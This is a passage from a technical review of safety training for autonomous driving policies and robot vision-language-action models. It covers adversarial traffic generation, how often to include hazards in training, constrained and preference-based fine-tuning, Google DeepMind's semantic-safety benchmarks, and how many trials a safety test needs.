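CAT reduced crashes by about a third in both kinds of traffic, and the car still completed as much of its route. The results in recorded traffic are more independent evidence, since CAT also generated the dangerous test traffic. The policy still crashed in more than one in eight of the nine-second recorded scenes. Some of these crashes may have happened because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

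In CAT, only vehicles act as opponents, so the policy gets no extra practice with pedestrians or cyclists. The opponent also follows its chosen path to the end, even if the car being trained has moved out of the way. SEAL, a later method, lets the opponent react.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

CAT looks for likely collisions without checking whether the car could have escaped. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that this can spoil the training. If every action ends in a crash, every action receives about the same large penalty, so the policy cannot learn which response was better and may instead learn to drive overcautiously everywhere. They therefore require that at least one possible policy could get through each scene safely.

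Nobody can try every policy, so researchers approximate this condition, for example by calculating braking distances. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when another vehicle cuts in at a steady 10 m/s, and the car can brake at 5 m/s². Even if the car brakes instantly, it needs a gap of (20 − 10)²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. If it takes half a second to react and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, it needs about 17 m.

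In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use these two distances to separate unavoidable collisions from difficult ones. At 8 m, a crash is certain unless the other vehicle speeds up or the car steers away. At 14 m, the car can avoid a crash by braking, but only if it reacts quickly. Their method guides opponents towards difficult but avoidable encounters. They designed it for testing, where an unavoidable crash is also of little use because it does not reveal a fault in the car.

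Judging scenes by braking distance alone would exclude those the car could escape by steering, so *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how far the car could move sideways before impact. It combines this with a learned estimate of how likely the current driving policy is to crash. The opponent trains to raise that risk, but whenever a crash is unavoidable or about to become so, the update serves only to make it avoidable again. ShieldVLA uses a similar switch to keep a robot in its safe set.

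Ruan and colleagues tested whether these scenes improve a policy by fine-tuning a simulated driver in each of eight situations, such as an unprotected left turn or another car running a red light. They trained on eight routes and tested on two others.

| Fine-tuning | Average collision rate | Lane changing | Obstacle straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| ChatScene, an earlier generator | 13.4% | 55.0% | 5.0% |
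| ScenePilot | 7.2% | 12.5% | 20.0% |

ScenePilot had the lower average, mainly because of lane changes and left turns, while ChatScene did better with obstacles. With ScenePilot, a combined score for safety, task performance and driving manners rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so the policy probably did not avoid crashes just by stopping.

But the driver was very simple and received only four numbers, of which the only one about other traffic was a yes/no signal for a vehicle ahead. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned the driver separately for each of the eight situations, so the results do not show that one policy could learn them all.

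Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver to help identify scenes that are dangerous but solvable, then fine-tune the scene generator to produce more of them. This check may reject some useful scenes, since a better driver might handle ones that the expert can't. They also train a model to predict how well the current policy will do in each scene, and use its predictions to choose scenes of suitable difficulty. The full method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines.

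### How common to make the hazard

Suppose a car passes a parked van in every episode, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van once in 10,000 episodes. A million training episodes will contain about 100 such cases. If an engineer raises the share of these cases to 20%, there will be 200,000, but the hazard will be 2,000 times too common.

Making a hazard more common in training than on the road can teach the policy to brake when it should not. Suppose a car cannot see behind a van, and passing at full speed would hit a hidden pedestrian once in 10,000 times on the road but once in five times in training. Slowing down reduces the reward by 1, and hitting the pedestrian reduces it by 1,000. On the road, the expected penalty for passing at full speed is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, so the reward favours keeping up speed. In training, it is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the policy learns to slow down for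 every van. Making the hazard 2,000 times as common has the same effect here as making the penalty 2,000 times as large.

Slowing down may be the right behavior. If so, the original penalty was too small, and the engineer should raise it openly rather than through the choice of training scenes.

The engineer can also correct the balance by weighting each episode by its true frequency divided by its frequency in training:

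- Hazard episodes: 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005
- Ordinary episodes: 0.9999/0.8 ≈ 1.25

The 200,000 hazard episodes then count as 200,000 × 0.0005 = 100 episodes, the same number as without the extra cases. This removes the policy's incentive to slow down for every van, but it also returns the hazard's influence on training to its original low level.

The extra cases still make that influence more accurate. If each case has a similar effect, the random error in their total is about 10% with 100 cases and 0.2% with 200,000. The engineer can also choose an intermediate weight, such as 0.05, which would make hazard episodes about 1% of the weighted total, 100 times their true share.

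The correction matters less when the car can detect the danger in advance. The policy can then learn to brake when the pedestrian is already walking towards the road and to keep its speed otherwise. The distortion is worst when dangerous and harmless situations look the same at the moment the car has to decide.

CAT's published algorithm creates an attack in every training episode and applies no correcting weights. Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 ordinary scenes and 100 dangerous ones.

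In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for a good mix of scenes by training ten copies of a policy on different mixes for 25,000 steps each. They kept the copies that drove best, along with what those copies had learned, and combined and altered their mixes for the next round. After 12 rounds, or 3 million steps, they averaged the most successful mixes into a fixed six-stage schedule of 300,000 steps.

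The danger rises and falls over the schedule. The first stage has dense traffic, and the second has smooth, well-spaced traffic. The third stage is fast and crowded, and the fourth has difficult road layouts but few vehicles. The last two stages are calm.

They compared this schedule with other methods on Waymo scenes and on nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of episodes with a collision, then the share in which the car left the road.

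| Training | Waymo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 79.6% / 18.2% / 2.8% | 65.5% / 22.2% / 9.4% |
| Easy to difficult | 81.0% / 15.2% / 2.6% | 66.5% / 22.9% / 9.2% |
| CAT | 81.6% / 16.2% / 2.0% | 66.5% / 20.0% / 10.6% |
| Six-stage schedule | 85.4% / 13.2% / 1.6% | 69.2% / 21.9% / 5.3% |

The schedule had the highest success rate on both sets. On nuScenes, though, it had slightly more collisions than CAT, and its higher success rate came from leaving the road less often. The search had used other nuScenes scenes to choose the best mixes, so the test data was not completely unfamiliar. The six stages came from one search, and another search might have found a different order.

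### The same scenes can help one planner and not another

Theocharous and colleagues used their dangerous scenes to fine-tune two *planners*, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. They first tested how well each planner predicted a safe path in 20 new dangerous scenes. For UniAD, the average distance from the reference path three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. For SparseDrive, it rose from 2.0 m to 2.4 m, although its predicted paths collided with other objects less often.

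They then ran a *closed-loop* test, in which the planner drives and its choices affect what it sees next. Each planner drove 2,000 times in a separate photorealistic simulator. These are the collision rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Threat | UniAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, approaching | 90.2% → 94.0% | 69.0% → 50.6% |
| Stationary vehicle | 33.1% → 23.1% | 56.3% → 19.7% |
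| Vehicle from the side | 76.8% → 78.4% | 32.8% → 14.4% |
| Overall | 66.7% → 65.2% | 52.7% → 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 24.5 percentage points, a relative reduction of 46.5%. UniAD hardly improved overall, even though it had learned to predict the reference paths much better. Predicting a good path from a recorded position is easier than recovering from the model's own earlier mistakes.

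Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the planners represent possible movements. SparseDrive starts from a fixed list of 18 typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the new paths raised the collision rate to 57.0%. The researchers did not test whether a similar list would help UniAD.

SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes through the training data, then got worse. The researchers reported the second-pass result of 28.2%, which is probably somewhat optimistic if they used the same benchmark to choose that pass.

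### Effects on ordinary driving

The main objection to adversarial training is that it can make a policy worse at ordinary driving, which is nearly all the driving it does. In one example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, a policy trained against rule-based attacks crashed less often but completed 62.4% of its route in recorded traffic, down from 72.9%.

Stoler and colleagues found another example when they compared several generators under the same conditions. They tested each policy in ordinary scenes, in harder recorded scenes and against five kinds of attack. The last three columns show averages across all seven settings.

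| Training | Success in ordinary scenes | Average success | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 49.8% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOSE | 43.5% | 31.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 50.5% | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with real crashes | 52.2% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 54.5% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with real crashes | 55.5% | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Training with GOOSE, which uses reinforcement learning to create attacks, was worse than training without attacks. CAT did not reduce success in ordinary scenes. Across the seven settings, it reduced crashes by about ten percentage points but increased road departures by about the same amount. The car is not necessarily safer, because it may be avoiding other vehicles by swerving off the road.

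Using real crashes to choose the attacks improved both CAT and SEAL. Success rose by an average of about three percentage points over the seven settings, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 9.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer road departures. When Stoler and colleagues left out the crash videos but kept the rest of their method, average success with SEAL fell from 42.8% to 38.4%, lower than with SEAL alone. The results varied by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

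Mixing ordinary scenes into the training data does not always prevent harm to planning in ordinary traffic. Half of the scenes that Theocharous and colleagues used for fine-tuning were ordinary, and UniAD's planning in ordinary traffic hardly changed. But SparseDrive's average distance from the recorded path three seconds ahead grew from 0.95 m to 1.62 m, and its predicted collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. A different path can be just as safe, so the distance alone does not prove that SparseDrive drove worse. A closed-loop test in ordinary traffic would have been more informative.

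Other experiments found no loss. CAT left route completion unchanged in its original tests, and in the comparison by Ye and colleagues it succeeded slightly more often than training on recordings alone. Mei and colleagues report fewer collisions and better route completion in both normal and adversarial traffic. Crude attacks did the most harm, and these results suggest that the damage depends on the kind of attack and is not inevitable.

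Crash and completion rates still may not reveal needless braking, because a car that slows down for every parked van may finish its route without a collision. Average speed gives some indication of it. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares policies trained with CAT and with a newer generator, SAGE, in ordinary recorded traffic. The SAGE policy drove 29% faster on average and completed 77% of its route, compared with 67% for the CAT policy. Its collision rate was 16%, against 18% for CAT, so driving more slowly did not make the CAT policy safer.

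## Fine-tuning large pretrained robot models for safety

A household robot needs to handle many tasks, unlike the simulated drivers that practised on dangerous traffic, which only had to drive. Developers therefore increasingly start from a vision-language-action model (VLA) that can already follow a range of written instructions, then fine-tune it.

### What a VLA learns from imitation

Li and colleagues describe three parts that nearly all VLAs share. A visual encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the written instruction. An action decoder then turns the result into motor commands. Some decoders pick each command from a fixed list of values, much as a language model picks its next word. Others produce continuous values, often for several future steps at once, which makes the movement smoother.

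The first two parts learn from images and text on the internet. The model then learns to copy robot demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, one of the main collections, contains about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot.

The internet data probably includes plenty of evidence that knives cut and plates break. But the imitation objective has no term for harm, so the model learns caution only indirectly, from operators who happened to be careful. In kitchen tests of five comparable models, Fan and colleagues found that the models that were better at the tasks were no safer. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

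### Five household hazards

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the constrained approach to this problem. The Peking University team trained a simulated one-armed mobile robot on three tasks: finding an object in a house, picking up an object in front of it, and fetching, which combines the two. They defined five kinds of hazard.

| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
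| Corner | The robot collides with something in a confined space |
| Blind spot | It hits an object that its cameras showed earlier but no longer show |
| Fragile collection | It disturbs an object in a dense group |
| Critical point | It dislodges something unstable, such as a knife at the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs a prohibited item, such as a gas canister |

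The simulator can check these rules automatically. To find unstable objects, for example, the program gives every object a tiny push, records which ones move, and then restores the scene.

Each violation has a cost of 1. If a hazard involves several steps, such as seeing a chair, turning away and then backing into it, the last step receives the cost. Bumping a door three times therefore has a higher total cost than knocking a knife off a table once. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs because severity depends on the setting, and they suggest adding weights for particular uses.

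The robot trained in a collection of 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes, with a library of 800,000 objects. About one house in 11 was kept for testing. The starting policy, SPOC, had learned by imitation in simulated houses. It is small for a VLA, so the results do not directly show that the method works on models with billions of parameters.

### Fine-tuning with a multiplier

Fine-tuning uses the Lagrangian method. The cost advantage again compares an action with the policy's average choice, and the reward advantage does the same for reward. Training makes an action more likely if

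(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

is positive. Suppose a shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.4 and a cost advantage of 0.2. With λ = 1 the result is 0.1, so the robot takes the shortcut more often. With λ = 3 it is −0.05, so the robot takes it less often. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier rises.

The formal version of the method allows a separate limit for each hazard, but the training procedure adds the five costs together and uses one multiplier. The robot can therefore offset more violations of one kind with fewer of another.

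Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the safety violations committed by FLaRe, a version of the same policy fine-tuned only for task reward. For finding objects, FLaRe committed about 11.6 violations per episode at the end of training, so the limit was 2.32. The robot's violations usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps, and its success rate continued to rise slowly after that.

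### Results on three tasks

The main comparisons are with FLaRe and with FLaRe-RS, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate, including unsafe successes, then the average number of violations per episode.

| Method | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 0.430 / 13.50 | 0.860 / 10.29 | 0.140 / 13.97 |
| FLaRe (reward only) | 0.822 / 12.36 | 0.912 / 7.08 | 0.605 / 43.36 |
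| FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | 0.750 / 4.76 | 0.918 / 7.50 | 0.450 / 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.637 / 8.08 |

Reward-only training made fetching much more successful but tripled violations, perhaps because a robot that gets further into a task has more chances to hit things. The fixed penalty reduced violations in finding and fetching, but also reduced success and did not make picking up any safer. SafeVLA had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on all three tasks.

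The paper's headline figure, an 83.58% reduction in cost, compares total cost across the three tasks, which is 10.31 for SafeVLA and 62.80 for FLaRe. Fetching affects this figure most because it makes up more than two-thirds of FLaRe's total. By task, the reductions are 85% for finding, 95% for picking up and 81% for fetching. A second table gives SafeVLA's fetching cost as 8.984 instead of 8.084, which would lower the headline figure to about 82%.

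The reported 3.85% gain in success is also relative. The average success rate rose from about 0.78 to 0.81, or three percentage points.

A robot that breaks a safety rule eight times while fetching an object is not safe in the ordinary sense. It met its target because the limit was set at a fifth of the baseline's very high number of violations. Zhang and colleagues say that a relative limit avoids choosing an arbitrary value, and it also makes algorithms easier to compare. But such a limit depends on how dangerous the baseline is, not on how much harm people would accept.

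Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA also eliminated episodes with more than ten violations. This claim probably does not cover fetching, where episodes averaged about eight violations.

They also counted violations of each kind separately, apparently in the finding task.

| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
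| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |

Corners and blind spots account for 96% of FLaRe's violations, so most of the improvement comes from bumping into fewer things while moving around. The paper's claim of consistent improvement across all five hazards holds against SPOC, but SafeVLA disturbed dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe did. With 200 test episodes, as in the main finding test, that would be 13 incidents compared with four, too few to be sure of a real difference. Still, a single limit on total violations would do little to prevent such an increase, because these incidents are a tiny part of the total.

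### The training scenes mattered more than the algorithm

To test the role of the hazards, Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm to train the robot to find objects in simple one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements. The cost rose from 1.854 to 5.01, and the success rate fell from 0.865 to 0.645. The robot had slightly more violations than FLaRe-RS, which used only a fixed penalty but was trained in the full set of houses.

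This agrees with the driving research, in which a policy learned little about dangers it rarely encountered. But the one-room scenes also lacked variety. A robot that has practised only in single rooms will probably do badly in a house with several, whether or not they contain hazards. Separating the two effects would have required varied houses with the hazards removed.

Changing the algorithm had a smaller effect. On the object-finding task, the cost was 1.64 with a PID-controlled multiplier and 3.33 with an augmented Lagrangian, which is above the limit of 2.32 but far below FLaRe's cost. Both versions had success rates close to the original.

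Zhang and colleagues also compared the adaptive multiplier with several fixed penalty weights. Some fixed weights met the cost limit, but with lower success rates than the adaptive method. Stricter limits led to fewer violations, though lowering the limit from 20% to 10% of FLaRe's cost slightly reduced success.

ShieldVLA and *SafeDojo* later had better results than SafeVLA in their own tests, by predicting harm before it happens.

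### A hardware demonstration without measurements

Zhang and colleagues ran a trained object-pickup policy on a physical robot with two arms and human-like hands. They report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, and they published videos.

The demonstration shows that the policy can run on hardware but gives little evidence about safety. Zhang and colleagues report no success rate, number of trials or violation count, and no comparison with a policy trained without the cost. The robot also relied on a separate pretrained model to convert camera images into object positions, and the team adjusted the simulator to match the robot's movements. The demonstration did not cover finding or fetching, where most violations had occurred. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on simulation as a main limitation.

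### Learning from two successful attempts

SafeVLA needed millions of trial-and-error steps. Fan and colleagues tried a method that needs only a fixed set of attempts, sorted by how safe they were. They used π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on ten simulated tasks in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate.

They ran the model eight times from each of 200 starting positions. It completed the task in 1,577 of the 1,600 attempts, but 202 of these successes were unsafe, almost always because the arm had pushed another object more than 5 mm. They paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position, which gave 607 pairs. A reward for completing the task would be the same for both attempts in every pair.

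*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward. Let E be the model's average error when it tries to reproduce the actions in an attempt, and let ΔE be how much that error has changed since training began. For each pair, training minimises

log( 1 + exp( 200 × [ΔE(safe) − ΔE(unsafe)] ) ) + 20 × E(safe).

At first both changes are zero, so the first term is log 2, or about 0.69. If the error falls by 0.002 on the safe attempt and rises by 0.003 on the unsafe one, the first term drops to 0.31. The model becomes more likely to move as it did in the safe attempt and less likely to repeat the unsafe one.

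The first term alone could also fall if the model got worse at reproducing both attempts, provided it got worse faster on the unsafe one. The second term discourages this by keeping the model close to the safe attempt. In preliminary runs with a factor of 500 or 1,000 instead of 200, the errors rose on both attempts.

Fan and colleagues tested each policy on 200 episodes with new starting positions. They also tried ordinary copying on selected attempts.

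| Training | Success rate | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original π0.5) | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Copying random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Copying random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Copying safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| DPO, average of three training runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

Training the model to copy only safe successes made little difference, probably because 87% of the successes were already safe, so removing the rest barely changed the data. Copying also gives the model no examples of what to avoid, whereas preference training uses the unsafe attempts as well.

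The three DPO runs had 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% safe episodes. The best run alone therefore gives too favourable an impression, and the worst had only seven more safe episodes than the original model. Each run took 53 minutes on one high-end processor, not counting the time to collect the attempts.

The method can work only where the model sometimes succeeds safely. When the task was to lift a bowl beside a box of cookies, three starting positions produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so they provided no pairs. This would be a serious problem for the drawer task, where every success by every tested model broke a rule. The experiment also covered only one model and, in practice, one kind of violation, so it does not show whether a model trained to leave nearby objects alone would also grip more gently.

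### Giving people more room than objects

A robot moving along a pavement should usually keep further from a pedestrian than from a bin of the same size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, tested whether OmniVLA, a seven-billion-parameter navigation model, does this. They edited images recorded by a robot on outdoor pavements, replacing pedestrians with objects in the same positions.

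OmniVLA's planned path depended more on visual contrast than on whether an obstacle was a person or an object, which made no consistent difference. When the researchers made the same pedestrian stand out more from the background, the model took a wider detour.

Wang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the network's internal signals. These classifiers could tell people from objects, most easily in the middle layers, and could predict an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy. The model had this information, but imitation had not taught it to use the information when choosing a path.

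Their training method, SALSA, has two stages. The first uses 26,663 pairs of matching scenes, one with a person and one with an object. If the path passes the person at distance c₁ and the object at distance c₂, one term in the training objective is

max( 0, 0.15 − (c₁ − c₂) ),

with distances in metres. The model gets no penalty from this term once it gives the person at least 15 cm more room. The researchers also connected a middle layer directly to the part of the network that chooses actions. Another 15,236 pairs change the pedestrian's appearance, to discourage the model from treating people differently because of their clothes, age or gender.

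The second stage teaches the robot to react early. For every recorded frame, a program looks ahead about one second and finds the smallest distance to any obstacle. The training target depends on that distance:

- More than 30 cm: follow the recorded path.
- Between 15 and 30 cm: slow down and steer away.
- Less than 15 cm: stop.

An extra penalty protects the parts of the network that matter most for what it learned in the first stage.

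| Training | Frames with a near-collision | Person-or-object test |
|---|---|---|
| Original OmniVLA | 2,460 | 52.8% |
| First stage only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
| Both stages | 334 | 93.0% |

The test set had 4,902 frames, and a planned path counted as a near-collision if it came within 60 cm of an obstacle. The first stage taught the model to distinguish people from objects but made near-collisions slightly more common. The second stage alone reduced near-collisions by 57.6%, but the model scored only 36.0% on the person-or-object test, so it needed both stages.

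The trained model scored 93% on the person-or-object test, but on average it gave people only 4.5 cm more room than matching objects. That is less than a third of the 15 cm target, and a pedestrian would hardly notice it. The large drop in near-collisions matters more because it applies to both people and objects.

These figures come from paths planned on recorded scenes, where people could not react to the robot. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on a physical robot and report a 76% increase in its distance from pedestrians.

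### What Google DeepMind trains its robot models to do

Google DeepMind has given the most detailed public account of safety training by a commercial developer in this area. Much of it concerns *semantic safety*, or following common-sense rules that depend on what things are, such as not pointing a knife at a person. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a collection of test questions about semantic safety. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the developers also used questions of this kind to train Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about scenes and plans tasks.

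*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 images, each with a rule about what the robot may do. Under one rule, the robot can carry up to 10 kg in each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and must not lift anything heavier. The model then has to point to the objects the robot may lift.

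The leading models of September 2025 were much better at recognising a danger in a written description than at applying a rule to an image. On average, they identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time. But when they had to follow a rule about which objects in an image they could point to, even the best model violated it in 38.6% of cases.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini Robotics-ER model on just 200 images with rules. They first gave it worked examples to copy, in which the model lists every object, marks each one as permitted or prohibited, and points only to the permitted ones. Next, they used reinforcement learning, penalizing the model whenever it pointed to a prohibited object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested, and its written reasoning became about half as long. Its accuracy on pointing tasks hardly changed,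 although the penalty could have taught it to point at nothing.

This trains the model's judgement about which object to choose, but not how the arm moves towards it. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a robot policy was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was nearby. In the simulator's video, the gripper touched the hand. The danger came from the gripper's path, not from the instruction or the choice of object.

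Google DeepMind uses several layers to address both problems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and can trigger separate low-level systems, for example to avoid collisions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a VLA that can control an entire humanoid, along with a new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that gives it instructions. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

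A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests this supervising role. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break the robot's operating rules, stopping the robot in an emergency, keeping the VLA from attempting tasks it is unlikely to complete, and asking a person for help when an instruction is unclear.

The announcements present these safety gains as improvements in the reasoning model. They do not describe training the VLA's movements with a cost or penalty, the approach SafeVLA takes. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind reports significant gains on the safety benchmarks and tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property.

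## Testing the trained robot, and where learned safety fails to generalise

Most robot benchmarks record only whether the robot completed its task. To find out whether safety training worked, a tester also has to record what happened during the task, and then repeat the test in conditions the robot did not train in.

### Successful robots that break the rules

Fan and colleagues applied their library of safety rules to 24 VLAs. They tested 18 on simulated tabletop tasks and nine in simulated kitchens, including three that they tested in both settings. An episode counts as safe if it breaks none of the rules that apply to its task.

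Fifteen of the tabletop models completed more than 90% of their tasks but were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each model's successes broke at least one rule. The table gives some examples.

| Setting | Model | Success | Safe episodes | Unsafe successes, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| Tabletop | GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
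| Tabletop | OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Kitchen | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Kitchen | π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was the most successful model in the kitchens but ranked only sixth of the nine models for safety. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than OpenVLA-7B but was safe less often. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens, partly because it seldom succeeded, but its violations were the most severe of the nine.

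Within a set of tasks, the more successful models tended to be slightly safer, but the link was weak. The most successful model was also the safest in only two of the five sets.

Over 18,000 episodes, the robot broke a rule in 58% of failed attempts and 22% of successful ones. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap, since they could cause both failures and violations. A robot can also fail safely by doing nothing, but Fan and colleagues found that in 70 of 81 combinations of model and task set, the robot touched something in every safe failure. Inaction therefore hardly affected the safety scores.

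Some violations may come from the task rather than the model. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues found the model with the smallest share of unsafe successes. In 26 tasks, even that model had some unsafe successes, and in four of these, more than half its successes were unsafe. The four included the drawer task, which no model completed safely, and turning on a microwave, where the best model broke a rule in 57.1% of its successes. A tester who gets such a result should examine the rule as well as the robot, because the task may require the contact that the rule forbids.

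### How far to trust simulated forces

In the kitchens, each model exceeded the 200 N contact limit in 34% to 52% of its episodes. The safety scores therefore depend heavily on how well the simulator computes forces. Fan and colleagues warn that the size of brief force peaks is partly an artefact of the software.

Counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps, or a tenth of a second, removed 64% of the force violations at the table and 30% in the kitchens. With this count, the fifteen most successful tabletop models were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes, and 26% to 46% of kitchen successes still broke a rule. The original count may be better for fragile objects, since a blow lasting a twentieth of a second can crack a glass.

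The ranking of models was more stable than the violation rates. Fan and colleagues made six moderate changes to the limits and checked whether the top model stayed the same. It did in 72 of 90 comparisons. But in 33 of the 90, the new limit did not change any model's score. The top model stayed the same in 39 of the other 57.

They also ran a small test on a real SO-101, a low-cost arm. They fine-tuned a VLA on 200 demonstrations, then had it try 40 times to put a package into a box on a table with other objects. It succeeded 26 times, but four of those successes broke a rule because the package slipped or fell from the gripper too early and still ended up in the box.

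With so few trials, the true share of unsafe successes could plausibly be from 6% to 34%. One of the researchers judged every attempt, and the test left out contact forces, the most common source of violations in the simulated kitchens. The robot displaced another object in five attempts. Four of those attempts failed, so a count of unsafe successes would exclude them.

### What a clean test proves

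Suppose the cup robot completes 200 test episodes without breaking anything. If its true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 1.5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%, though the robot could still break something about once in every 70 episodes.

For n clean episodes, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the upper bound as

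1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a robot breaks something in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a breakage. At 20 seconds each, that is a week of continuous running, not counting the time to reset the scene between episodes. If the robot breaks one object during the test, the tester needs about 47,000 episodes in total to reach the same bound.

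The formula assumes independent episodes. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, adds that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. If the robot handles ten new cups 20 times each without breaking any, those 200 trials count as only ten when the tester draws conclusions about cups in general. The upper bound on the share of cups that would break in such a test is then 26%.

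Most tests record at least one violation. A different formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, works for any number of violations. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used it to decide whether to accept a policy from an outside supplier. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its total cost exceeded a budget, so a robot could not pass by standing still or by finishing the task dangerously. A policy passed only if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

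One simulated car, trained with a Lagrange multiplier, failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, which was too high to pass. When GS and colleagues added a little noise to the motor commands, the same policy failed in 4.44% of episodes, with an upper bound of 4.93%, and passed. The noise is very unlikely to have made the car safer. A policy this close to the threshold passes or fails partly by luck, and testing it under many conditions gives it more chances to pass by luck. GS and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence for each condition when they tested several.

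Comparing two robots also takes more trials than most hardware experiments include. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an example with 20 trials per policy, where even with a difference of 18 percentage points, the policy that looks worse has more than a one in ten chance of being better. Simulation can replace some real trials, but in one method the survey describes, it replaced at most a quarter of them, and only when simulated and real results were closely correlated.

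The bound applies only to conditions similar to those tested, however many episodes a tester runs. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem outside robotics, in simulated diabetes care. Policies that met their safety constraints during training often broke them when treating new patients.

### When the scene looks different

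Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA, their constrained household robot, in simulated houses where they changed the lighting, the colours of walls, floors and other parts of the building, or the materials of objects and furniture. The table gives the average number of violations per episode.

| Task | Normal | Colour | Lighting | Materials | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.21 |
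| Picking up | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Fetching | 8.98 | 15.34 | 8.52 | 8.24 | 12.50 |

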